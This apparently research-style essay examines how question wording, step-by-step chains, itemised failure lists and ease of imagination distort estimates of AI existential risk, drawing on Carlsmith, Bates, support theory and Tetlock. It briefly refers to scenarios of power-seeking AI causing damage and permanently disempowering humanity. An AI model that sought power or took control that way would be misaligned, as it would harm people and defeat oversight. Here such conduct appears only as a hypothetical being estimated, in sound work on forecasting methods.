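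Differences between respondents are a weaker explanation because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random. This matters because the choice of respondents can affect estimates far more than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, answering an adapted version of the general question before the event, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers.

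Some researchers may also have read the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI. That probability could legitimately be higher than the total risk. Others might not count a human failure to control AI as something that "AI advances" caused, in which case one event would not include the other.

The version with a time limit gives some reason to suspect a conjunction error anyway. Extinction within 100 years is also a narrower event than extinction at any time, and researchers did give it lower probabilities. They seem to have lowered their estimates when the extra detail was a deadline, but not when it was a cause. We would expect this if an explanation makes an event seem more likely, since a deadline explains nothing. Still, the survey is much weaker evidence of the error than the Istanbul experiment.

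The survey contains a larger contradiction, in which the more concrete question had the opposite effect. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every job, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. These dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Before answering, the second group had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But thinking about particular jobs may have brought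 obstacles to mind, and detail that shows what would have to be overcome can make a prediction less convincing.

Grace and colleagues' October 2025 paper covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That finding is about policy, so it doesn't show whether the gap between answers to the two extinction questions has persisted.

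### Whether language models make the same error

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up the conjunction error. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, gave an early OpenAI model the Linda problem, and it chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. They suspected that the problem was in its training data. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, wrote new problems of the same kind and found that models' answers changed with logically irrelevant details, such as people's names. A model that answers the Linda problem correctly may therefore have learned the answer to that problem without learning the rule behind it. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are poor evidence about current systems.

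Kauk's 2026 study used much newer models and gave them the general AI Impacts question word for word, but not the loss-of-control version. The models picked loss of control as the most likely main cause in 88% of their answers. If a model gives the median answer of 10% for extinction from any AI cause, it must give 10% or less for extinction from loss of control to be coherent. Asking each question in a separate conversation would show whether the models' answers stay within this limit.

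Such a test would need many repetitions, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Kauk measured a reliability of 0.54 for one answer and 0.85 for the average of five, where 1 means perfect consistency. Memorized survey results are a harder problem, because a model trained on the AI Impacts results could reproduce the researchers' 5% and 10% without making its own judgment. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

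### Multiplying too many steps

Someone who worries about being carried away by a story can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that this often makes the story seem less likely than it is, a mistake he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. His win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but Silver's method is suspect.

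As with the survival stories, multiplying the probabilities is valid if people judge each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, but this is hard to do properly. For example, a candidate who has survived three stages that were expected to end his campaign is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than it seemed at the start.

Suppose a candidate must survive six stages, and there is a 30% chance that he has solid support. If he has it, he has a 95% chance of surviving each stage. Otherwise, his chance at each stage is only 30%. Before the first stage, his overall chance of surviving it is about 50%.

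| Stage | Chance of surviving it, given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 91% | 25% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% |
| 6 | 95% | 22% |

A forecaster who used 50% for each of the six stages would get 1.6%, while the right answer is 22%, about 14 times as high. Both figures come from multiplying six probabilities, but this forecaster didn't adjust the later ones to account for the candidate's earlier successes.

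Reluctance to give very high probabilities causes a similar error. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can give a six-step story at most 53% and a twelve-step story at most 28%, even if the extra steps are almost certain once the others have happened. A writer can therefore make a story look less likely by dividing it into more steps, without changing what has to happen.

Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. An AI that causes enormous damage might frighten governments into banning similar systems, which would reduce the chance of a second, larger disaster. So taking the earlier steps into account doesn't always raise the estimate. Some outcomes also need many things to happen. Someone who judges such an outcome as a whole may not notice this, and can easily overlook a step that will probably fail.

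### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith knew about the multiple stage fallacy when he estimated the risk of an AI takeover by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he judged each of his six premises assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
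| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

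Carlsmith did adjust for the earlier premises. For example, he thought trillion-dollar damage became much more likely once people had strong incentives to build such systems and found them hard to make safe. His 65% estimate already includes that increase, so a critic who raised it for the same reason would count the connection twice.

To check whether the number of premises was lowering his answer, Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three. He gave 65% to the arrival of the technology, 35% to safety being much harder, and 20% to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original result. This would be good evidence if someone else had made the shorter estimate without seeing the longer one. But Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in six premises and was trying to make his numbers agree, so he didn't think the check did much to remove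 the possible biases.

His estimate was also very unstable. He got about 1% with low but reasonable values for each premise, and about 40% with high ones. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

This makes Carlsmith's later move from about 5% to more than 10% less dramatic than it sounds. Bates notes in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published how he changed the premises to reach the new figure. Small changes would have been enough. Raising the first, second and fourth premises by 10 percentage points each, and the third and fifth by 6, gives 10.2%. Carlsmith may have learned something important about AI, or decided that his chain of premises had made the risk look too small, but we can't tell which from the new total.

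Carlsmith's original figure was a lower bound, since somebody might, for instance, build a power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. But he also had reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. The whole argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to account for these doubts in his probabilities, though he admitted this was difficult.

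Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the median of the reviewers' results was 9.15%, but they disagreed widely. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. A few reviewers gave no usable total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into premises. If they thought the division made the risk look too small, the median leaves out the reviewers whose objection is most relevant here.

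*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also notes that sceptics often distrust such an argument because it is abstract and has many steps, even when they can't find a specific flaw. They have good reason to allow for errors nobody has noticed. But multiplying the six premises' probabilities already lowers the estimate to reflect that all six must be true. Lowering it again just because there are six would count the argument's length twice.

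### How Bates got 1.6%

Bates's essay arrives at a much lower probability from a similar chain of steps. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, asking them to estimate the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, this one had no deadline and assumed that someone builds AGI.

Respondents also estimated the total risk directly, which allows a rough test of the multiple stage fallacy. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers to the six steps gives 18.7%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. In both groups, multiplying the steps gave a lower total, as Yudkowsky would expect, but by only about a fifth to a quarter. Some of the difference may come from multiplying averages instead of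 each person's own answers.

Bates got from 18.7% to 1.6% with a method that other researchers had developed to estimate how many alien civilisations exist. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, so the answers could come from different people. It then multiplied the six answers and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher.

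Low answers strongly affect such a product because high ones can't make up for them. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has a 10% chance, the product is 1.3%, and it stays at 1.3% even if a sixth step has a 100% chance.

Bates summarised the 5,000 results with the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root of the product (where n is the number of probabilities) and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, compared with a simple mean of 25.5%. For Bates's results it gives 1.6%, compared with about 9.6%.

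Readers of the essay objected to both the random mixing and the choice of average. People who are optimistic about one step may also be optimistic about the others, and random mixing loses this pattern by combining their answers with those of pessimists. In reply, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together and averaged the products.

| How Bates combined the answers | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
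|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different respondents mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cuts the simple mean by almost half, but switching to the geometric mean makes the result six to eight times smaller.

Which average is right depends on what the results represent. Bates describes them as possible worlds, some with a low risk and some with a high one. In that case the chance of catastrophe is the simple mean, with each world weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a world with a 0.1% risk, and a 10% chance that we live in one with a 50% risk. The chance of catastrophe is

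(90% × 0.1%) + (10% × 50%) ≈ 5.1%

The geometric mean of odds, weighted the same way, would be only 0.2%. Someone who used it to set betting odds would lose money on average.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people are estimating the same probability. One of its defenders cited two large comparisons of forecasts in which it did better than the simple mean. But those comparisons are weak support for using it here, because most of Bates's 5,000 results each combine answers from up to six people and so don't represent anyone's forecast.

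Bates thought there was a reasonable case for either average and considered the spread of the results more important than any single number. The spread does show that a middling estimate can hide the possibility that the risk is either very low or very high. But if the results represent possible worlds, as Bates describes them, the survey implies a probability of catastrophe of about 10%, not 1.6%, or 17% if each person's answers are kept together.

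## How listing more causes changes the judged total

Dividing an outcome into the different ways it could come about, which psychologists call *unpacking*, usually makes it seem more likely, whereas dividing a story into steps that must all happen can make it seem too unlikely. Replacing "AI causes a catastrophe" with a list of particular catastrophes is an example of unpacking. If the list ends with "or anything else", it covers the same futures as the general phrase, so a coherent estimate would not change.

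### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Someone comparing a hypothesis A with its rival B judges how strongly the evidence that comes to mind supports each, and the probability of A is its share of the total:

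P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. Its units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. The formula implies that a person's probabilities for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" add up to 100%, and the results of experiments with two hypotheses are mostly consistent with this. With three or more hypotheses, people's separate judgments tend to add up to more than 100%. Judgments are *subadditive* when the probabilities people give the parts add up to more than the probability they give the whole, and *superadditive* when they add up to less.

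A general description gets less support than it should because people don't think of everything it covers. Brenner and Koehler distinguish implicit disjunctions, such as "natural causes", from explicit ones, which name their components. Naming a component can remind people of something they had forgotten, or make them take a remembered possibility more seriously. In a later version of the theory, from 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed for a further increase when people judge each component separately:

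s(general description) ≤ s(list judged as a whole) ≤ sum of s(each item judged separately)

Suppose someone gives 1 unit of support to "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and 9 to "it does not", so their estimate is 1/10, or 10%. Someone else then replaces the first description with a list of four causes. The person gives 1 unit to an AI seizing control, 0.8 to terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, 0.7 to a war over AI and 0.5 to any other AI catastrophe. Catastrophe now has 3 units of support, so the estimate rises to 3/12, or 25%, although the person has learned nothing about AI.

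If the list also splits the good outcomes into successful alignment, an effective ban, gradual adaptation and anything else, their total support might rise from 9 units to 18.

| What the list itemises | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Failures only | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Successes only | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Both sides | 3 | 18 | 14% |

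If listing specific scenarios increases support for failure by one factor and support for success by another, the judged odds of catastrophe are multiplied by the first factor divided by the second. In the last row this ratio is 3/2, so the judged risk stays above its original 10%. Adding success stories cancels the effect only if they increase support for success by the same factor as support for failure, and people find success stories harder to write.

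However, the theory doesn't imply that the original 10% is correct. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability of various causes for a randomly chosen American death. The students gave "natural causes" an average of 58%, but their averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when they were divided into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. More than nine in ten American deaths at the time were natural, so listing specific causes made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate.

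Perhaps the students assumed that the researchers had named heart disease because it was important. To test this kind of explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. People knew the researchers hadn't chosen the digit, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

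Outside the laboratory, a list of causes can contain useful information about the risk. Someone who learns that a careful biologist considers AI-designed pathogens a serious danger has a reason to raise their estimate of AI risk, apart from any effect of listing causes separately.

*Support Theory* also reports that the effect is smaller when people estimate how often something happens than when they estimate the probability of a single case. The paper reports a larger effect when the evidence fits many hypotheses at once, as when every murder suspect had a motive. Rapid progress in AI is evidence of this kind because it makes a takeover, a terrorist attack and an arms race all seem more likely. Someone who considers them one at a time may count the same progress fully toward each.

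### What people miss when a cause is not on the list

If naming a cause increases its judged probability, leaving it out should reduce that probability. The best-known test used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of work from 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

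People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 of the 100 failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 39 failures. If the second group had noticed what was missing, it would have assigned about 47 failures to "all other problems", but it assigned only 14. It assigned the other 33 to the branches still on the tree.

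Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they raised the last category by only about half as much as they should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. Adding detail beneath the existing branches had only a small effect. By analogy, splitting "AI seizes control" into two entries could affect an estimate more than a longer description of how an AI might seize control.

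People in this experiment already knew that the car had not started, so leaving out causes could only make the remaining ones look more important. An estimate of AI risk also has to include the chance that no catastrophe happens, so people can mistakenly assign an omitted failure's probability to that outcome and underestimate the total risk. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument about failure lists, since it suggests that long lists can inflate estimates of particular dangers and that people who add a catch-all to a short list will still give it too little probability.

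Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues reported a similar problem among doctors in 1995. In one experiment, 59 Stanford physicians read about a woman who had come to an emergency room with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. All of them knew that their answers had to add up to 100%. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%. The second group gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

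Physicians who saw the short list gave gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy a combined probability of 50%, while those who saw the long list gave them 31%. The list affected the answers even though the probabilities had to total 100%.

In another of their experiments, 52 doctors each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. No doctor saw more than one outcome, so none of them could notice that the total was impossible. The same is true of people who each study a single AI risk and whose estimates somebody later adds together.

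The effect can also influence practical decisions. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches assigned probabilities in a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Intelligence analysts show unpacking effects too. In all these cases, knowing the subject at most reduced the effect.

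### Drift towards equal shares

People may also start by dividing probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen tested this in five studies published in 2005 and found that answers were biased towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for ranges of values for a number. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen concluded that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, such as named causes being easier to recall, could not fully explain the bias.

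A simple version of their idea is

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of categories, belief is what the person would say without any drift, and w is the strength of the drift. Suppose that someone's belief in an AI catastrophe is 4% and w is 0.2.

| Categories on the form | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One for catastrophe, one for no catastrophe | 13.2% |
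| Four kinds of catastrophe, one for no catastrophe | 19.2% |
| One for catastrophe, four kinds of good outcome | 7.2% |

In this example, even the plain yes-or-no question more than triples the estimate, because 4% is far from an equal share. An itemised list is therefore not always worse than a general question. Whether it is worse depends on how the person's belief compares with the share of the categories that describe a catastrophe.

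The same drift could affect the survival-story method of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which asks people to judge four yes-or-no steps in turn. With w at 0.2, someone who believes that each story has a 10% chance would write 18% for each. The resulting risk of doom would be 45%, but their beliefs imply 66%. The drift makes the estimate too low here because each step has one way to survive and one way to fail, so an equal split gives survival a 50% chance at each step, well above the 10% this person believes.

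The 2021 survey of AI safety researchers had six categories, so an equal share would have been about 17%. The categories had similar medians mainly because the medians combined the answers of people who disagreed, so the similarity is weak evidence of drift toward equal shares. Drift could still have affected the answers less visibly. Three of the five named stories involved AI with the wrong goals taking control. With equal shares, those stories would get half of the total if listed separately but only a quarter if combined into one entry. Because the survey assumed a catastrophe, this choice would have changed which kind of catastrophe looked most likely without changing P(doom).

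### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Doctors and car mechanics judge events that have happened many times. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political forecasts for about twenty years, studied a case more like AI risk in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), where experts imagined a wide range of futures for a country. Consultants who sell this exercise to businesses claim that it reduces overconfidence.

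Tetlock's experts considered how Canada might break up and what might happen to Japan's economy. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to roughly 100% before they thought through the scenarios. Afterward, they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158%. Their forecasts also became less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

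Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and often doubt themselves. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenarios affected them more. According to Econlib, foxes who specialised in the country concerned were affected most. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories and stayed as accurate as before, while foxes took unlikely possibilities too seriously and became less accurate.

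LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, writes that imagining a change raised its judged probability more than imagining the status quo raised the judged probability of no change. More detailed scenarios made the problem worse. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, the hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, but the foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given after the exercise.

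Rescaling probabilities to add up to 100% does not necessarily undo the effect of considering specific scenarios. Suppose a fox-type forecaster first gives a 40% chance that Canada will break up. After considering specific scenarios, the forecaster gives a total of 90% to the ways it could break up and 68% to the ways it could stay together, which adds up to 158%. Dividing both figures by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the probability of a break-up is now 57% instead of the original 40%.

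The impossible totals are clear mistakes, but the evidence about accuracy is weaker. LeCompte calls it limited, and Canada is only one country. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, the independence side lost by about one percentage point. Experts who had raised their probability of secession were wrong about the outcome, but they may have been right to consider it a serious possibility.

People who write AI scenarios resemble the experts Tetlock found most susceptible. They specialise in the subject, imagine enormous changes, and many pride themselves on taking strange ideas seriously. But nobody has run his exercise on them. His experts considered outcomes on both sides, and their totals rose above 100%, which showed that something was wrong. A list that covers only failures could hide the problem. It might raise someone's P(doom) from 10% to 25% and lower their estimated chance of success from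 90% to 75%. Those figures still add up to 100%, so checking the total would not reveal any bias.

Later evidence suggests that imagining more futures does not have to make forecasts worse. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario training, training in probability, or no training. The scenario training taught people to consider more possibilities, but also to avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

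Over the following months, people with scenario training forecast world events more accurately than untrained people, and those with probability training did better still. The differences were modest. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. For people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

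Mellers and colleagues did not test the warnings separately, so the improvement may have come from the warnings, from imagining more futures, or from both. The tournament also published forecasters' scores and asked about events whose outcomes were usually known within a few months, which gave forecasters feedback that someone estimating the probability of extinction will never get.

### When a list makes the total smaller

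Unpacking does not always raise estimates. In 1999, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz asked some people how likely it was that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and others how likely it was that gasoline has the lower one. Exactly one of these must be true unless the two freezing points are equal, but the two groups' average answers added up to less than 100%. A plausible explanation is that people knew almost no evidence for the statement they were given and did not consider that they knew just as little for the other one.

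Questions about AI could have the same effect. Someone who has never thought about the subject may be asked how likely it is that "AI will permanently disempower humanity", think of no evidence for it, and answer 1%. The same person might also give a low probability that "humanity will keep control of AI forever", because they know of little evidence for that either.

In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues challenged support theory more directly. They compared people's estimates for general descriptions with estimates for lists of typical or unusual examples. For death from disease, a typical list might name heart disease, cancer and stroke, while an unusual list might name pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis. Both lists ended with "or any other disease". Listing typical examples didn't change people's estimates, but listing unusual ones lowered them. Sloman and colleagues thought that people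 interpret a category through its typical members. On this account, a list of unusual diseases draws attention away from common ones like heart disease, and the words "any other disease" don't fully bring it back.

Lists of AI catastrophes often contain unusual entries. In Bostrom's example, an AI turns the solar system into a calculator, and a reader who found that absurd might lower their estimate of AI risk as a whole. This would resemble Sloman's experiments only if the strange example displaced a more convincing catastrophe the reader already had in mind, such as an engineered pandemic. For a reader who has never imagined any AI catastrophe, even a strange example may provide the first support for the idea.

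The result also depends on how the person reaches a total. In Sloman's experiments, people gave a single probability for the whole list, so an unconvincing item could lower it. Someone using Bostrom's direct method gives each item its own probability and adds them up. A strange item can't lower that sum, since no probability is below zero. If the person assigns 1% to anything that seems barely possible, ten absurd stories will add 10 percentage points.

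A list of strange AI failures could lower a sceptical reader's estimate of the risk if they judge it as a whole, as with Sloman's unusual diseases. The same list could raise an open-minded specialist's estimate if they work through it item by item, as with Tetlock's scenarios. Reading it could therefore leave the two further apart.

### Percentages and "one in a million"

The way people are asked for an estimate can matter more than the list of causes. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, 912 American college graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute later gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

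The AI estimate fell by a factor of about 600,000 in the second version. People who think something is extremely unlikely may write 1 or 2% because these are the smallest percentages they normally use. But the second version may have pushed them too far the other way, since someone who has just read the odds of a freak accident might choose a number in the same range. The institute changed the examples and the form of the answer together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. We also can't tell which answer was closer to people's real views, and many may not have had a settled view.

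If respondents use 1% to mean "almost impossible", adding up their separate estimates is especially risky, because each new item adds far more probability than they intended. Ten rare failures at 1% each add up to 10% if they don't overlap, while ten at 1 in 30 million add up to 1 in 3 million.

AI researchers' answers seem steadier, since their medians differed by no more than a factor of two across the three AI Impacts questions about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent also answered a separate question about extremely bad outcomes, which provides another check on the group's answers. But all three extinction questions asked for percentages, so we don't know how far the researchers' estimates would fall if they had to answer "1 in X".

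In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Critics objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that no option covered anything slower. A researcher at the institute answered that panellists only had to say which scenario would match best, so "slow" included anything slower. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" in 2030 and 23% to choose "rapid". These answers can't show how the choice of scenarios affected P(doom), since they are predictions of how a panel will vote on AI's abilities. The researcher said the institute was also testing how its question wording affected the panel and would publish more about this.

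### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether itemising AI failures raises estimates of P(doom). The AI Impacts survey named only one cause, loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey varied the form of the answer but not the causes. The evidence that lists inflate estimates comes from studies of cars, illnesses, deaths and political crises. The effect probably applies to AI at least in part, but nobody has measured its size for AI or shown that it runs in the same direction for most people.

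A direct test would randomly divide people into four groups. One group would see no list, one a list of failures, one a list of successes, and one both lists. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the same clearly defined catastrophe by the same date. Support theory predicts the highest estimates in the group that sees only failures and the lowest in the group that sees only successes. If Sloman and colleagues are right, a list of strange failures should raise estimates less than a list of familiar ones, and may even lower them. Half of each group could answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", to test whether the list's effect depends on the answer format.

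The results would still not show whether people overestimated the danger after reading a list of failures or noticed risks they had overlooked. Researchers could learn more by giving the same people similar lists for questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether an AI system will cause a serious cyberattack. They could then check which version of the question produced more accurate forecasts.

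## How vividness and ease of imagination change judged risk

A list changes which dangers people consider, and some dangers are much easier to picture than others. Psychologists use *availability* to mean judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman described someone judging the risk of an expedition by imagining what could go wrong. A vivid account of many difficulties can make the expedition look extremely dangerous, even if none of them is likely. The same person may badly underestimate the risk if the real dangers are hard to imagine.

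Availability distorts people's beliefs even about ordinary causes of death. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes a study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. When other researchers counted reports of deaths in two newspapers, people's errors correlated closely with the coverage (0.85 and 0.89).

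Nobody has memories or news reports of an AI existential catastrophe to draw on, so anyone who judges its probability by how easily examples come to mind has to rely on imagined examples.

### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

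In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. Both experiments compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the differences could have come from a shift in either group or both. Similarly, someone who reads only the "Race" ending of AI 2027 may give a higher estimate of the risk than someone who reads only "Slowdown", but we couldn't tell from the difference whose estimate was better.

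Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms raised students' estimates of their own chance of catching the disease, while imagining the hard-to-picture ones lowered their estimates compared with those of students who only read about the disease.

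Stories of AI failure also differ in how easy they are to imagine. Readers can easily picture a stolen virus, but they may struggle to picture training that gives an AI slightly wrong goals, or institutions that slowly lose the ability to overrule their software. If Sherman and colleagues' result applies here, asking people to imagine the failures that are harder to picture could leave them less worried than a brief mention would.

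### When more examples are less convincing

In most early studies of availability, people who found examples easier to recall also recalled more of them, so either the ease or the number could have caused the effect. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two. They asked German students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then rate how assertive they were. Most people can think of eight or nine fairly easily, but find it hard to get past ten. Other students described occasions when they had been unassertive.

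| What students described | Self-rated assertiveness after six examples | After twelve examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive behaviour, first experiment (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Unassertive behaviour, first experiment | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Assertive behaviour, second experiment (scale of 1 to 9) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Unassertive behaviour, second experiment | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Students who came up with twelve examples of their own assertiveness thought they were less assertive than students who came up with six. They seem to have reasoned that an assertive person would not have found the task so hard. The first experiment had only 40 participants, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the second had 158 and a clearer result. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third, in which students could blame their difficulty on background music. In that case, twelve examples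 made them feel more assertive than six did.

Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies from 142 papers. In studies that followed the original design, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and people's judgments was about 0.25, so the number explained roughly 6% of the variation in their answers. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the effect by up to a third. Feelings of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. The rest may be partly because people who search for many examples also come across more counterexamples.

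However, the largest direct test did not find the effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve psychology experiments with a large, nationally representative American sample. All but the assertiveness experiment replicated. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* reports two more failures, with 392 participants in total, though these concerned how people come to like or dislike things. A single large study with a plan fixed in advance is harder to distort than a collection of small ones, so the true effect may be much weaker than the average published result.

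If the effect is real, having to write a long list of AI failures could make people less worried about AI. Suppose a workshop organiser asks one group for three ways AI could cause a catastrophe and another for twelve. Someone in the second group who gets stuck after seven may decide that the danger is exaggerated, despite having thought of more than twice as many ways as anyone in the first group. Asking people for twelve reasons why AI will be safe could likewise make them more worried.

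Reading a finished list takes much less effort than thinking of the entries oneself, so readers are more likely to raise their estimates when a list names more causes, as support theory predicts. Thinking of twelve ways AI could go wrong could therefore lower a person's estimate, while reading the same twelve could raise it. Weingarten and Hutchinson also found a much weaker effect of ease among people with strong existing attitudes, and many AI researchers on both sides of the debate probably have such attitudes.

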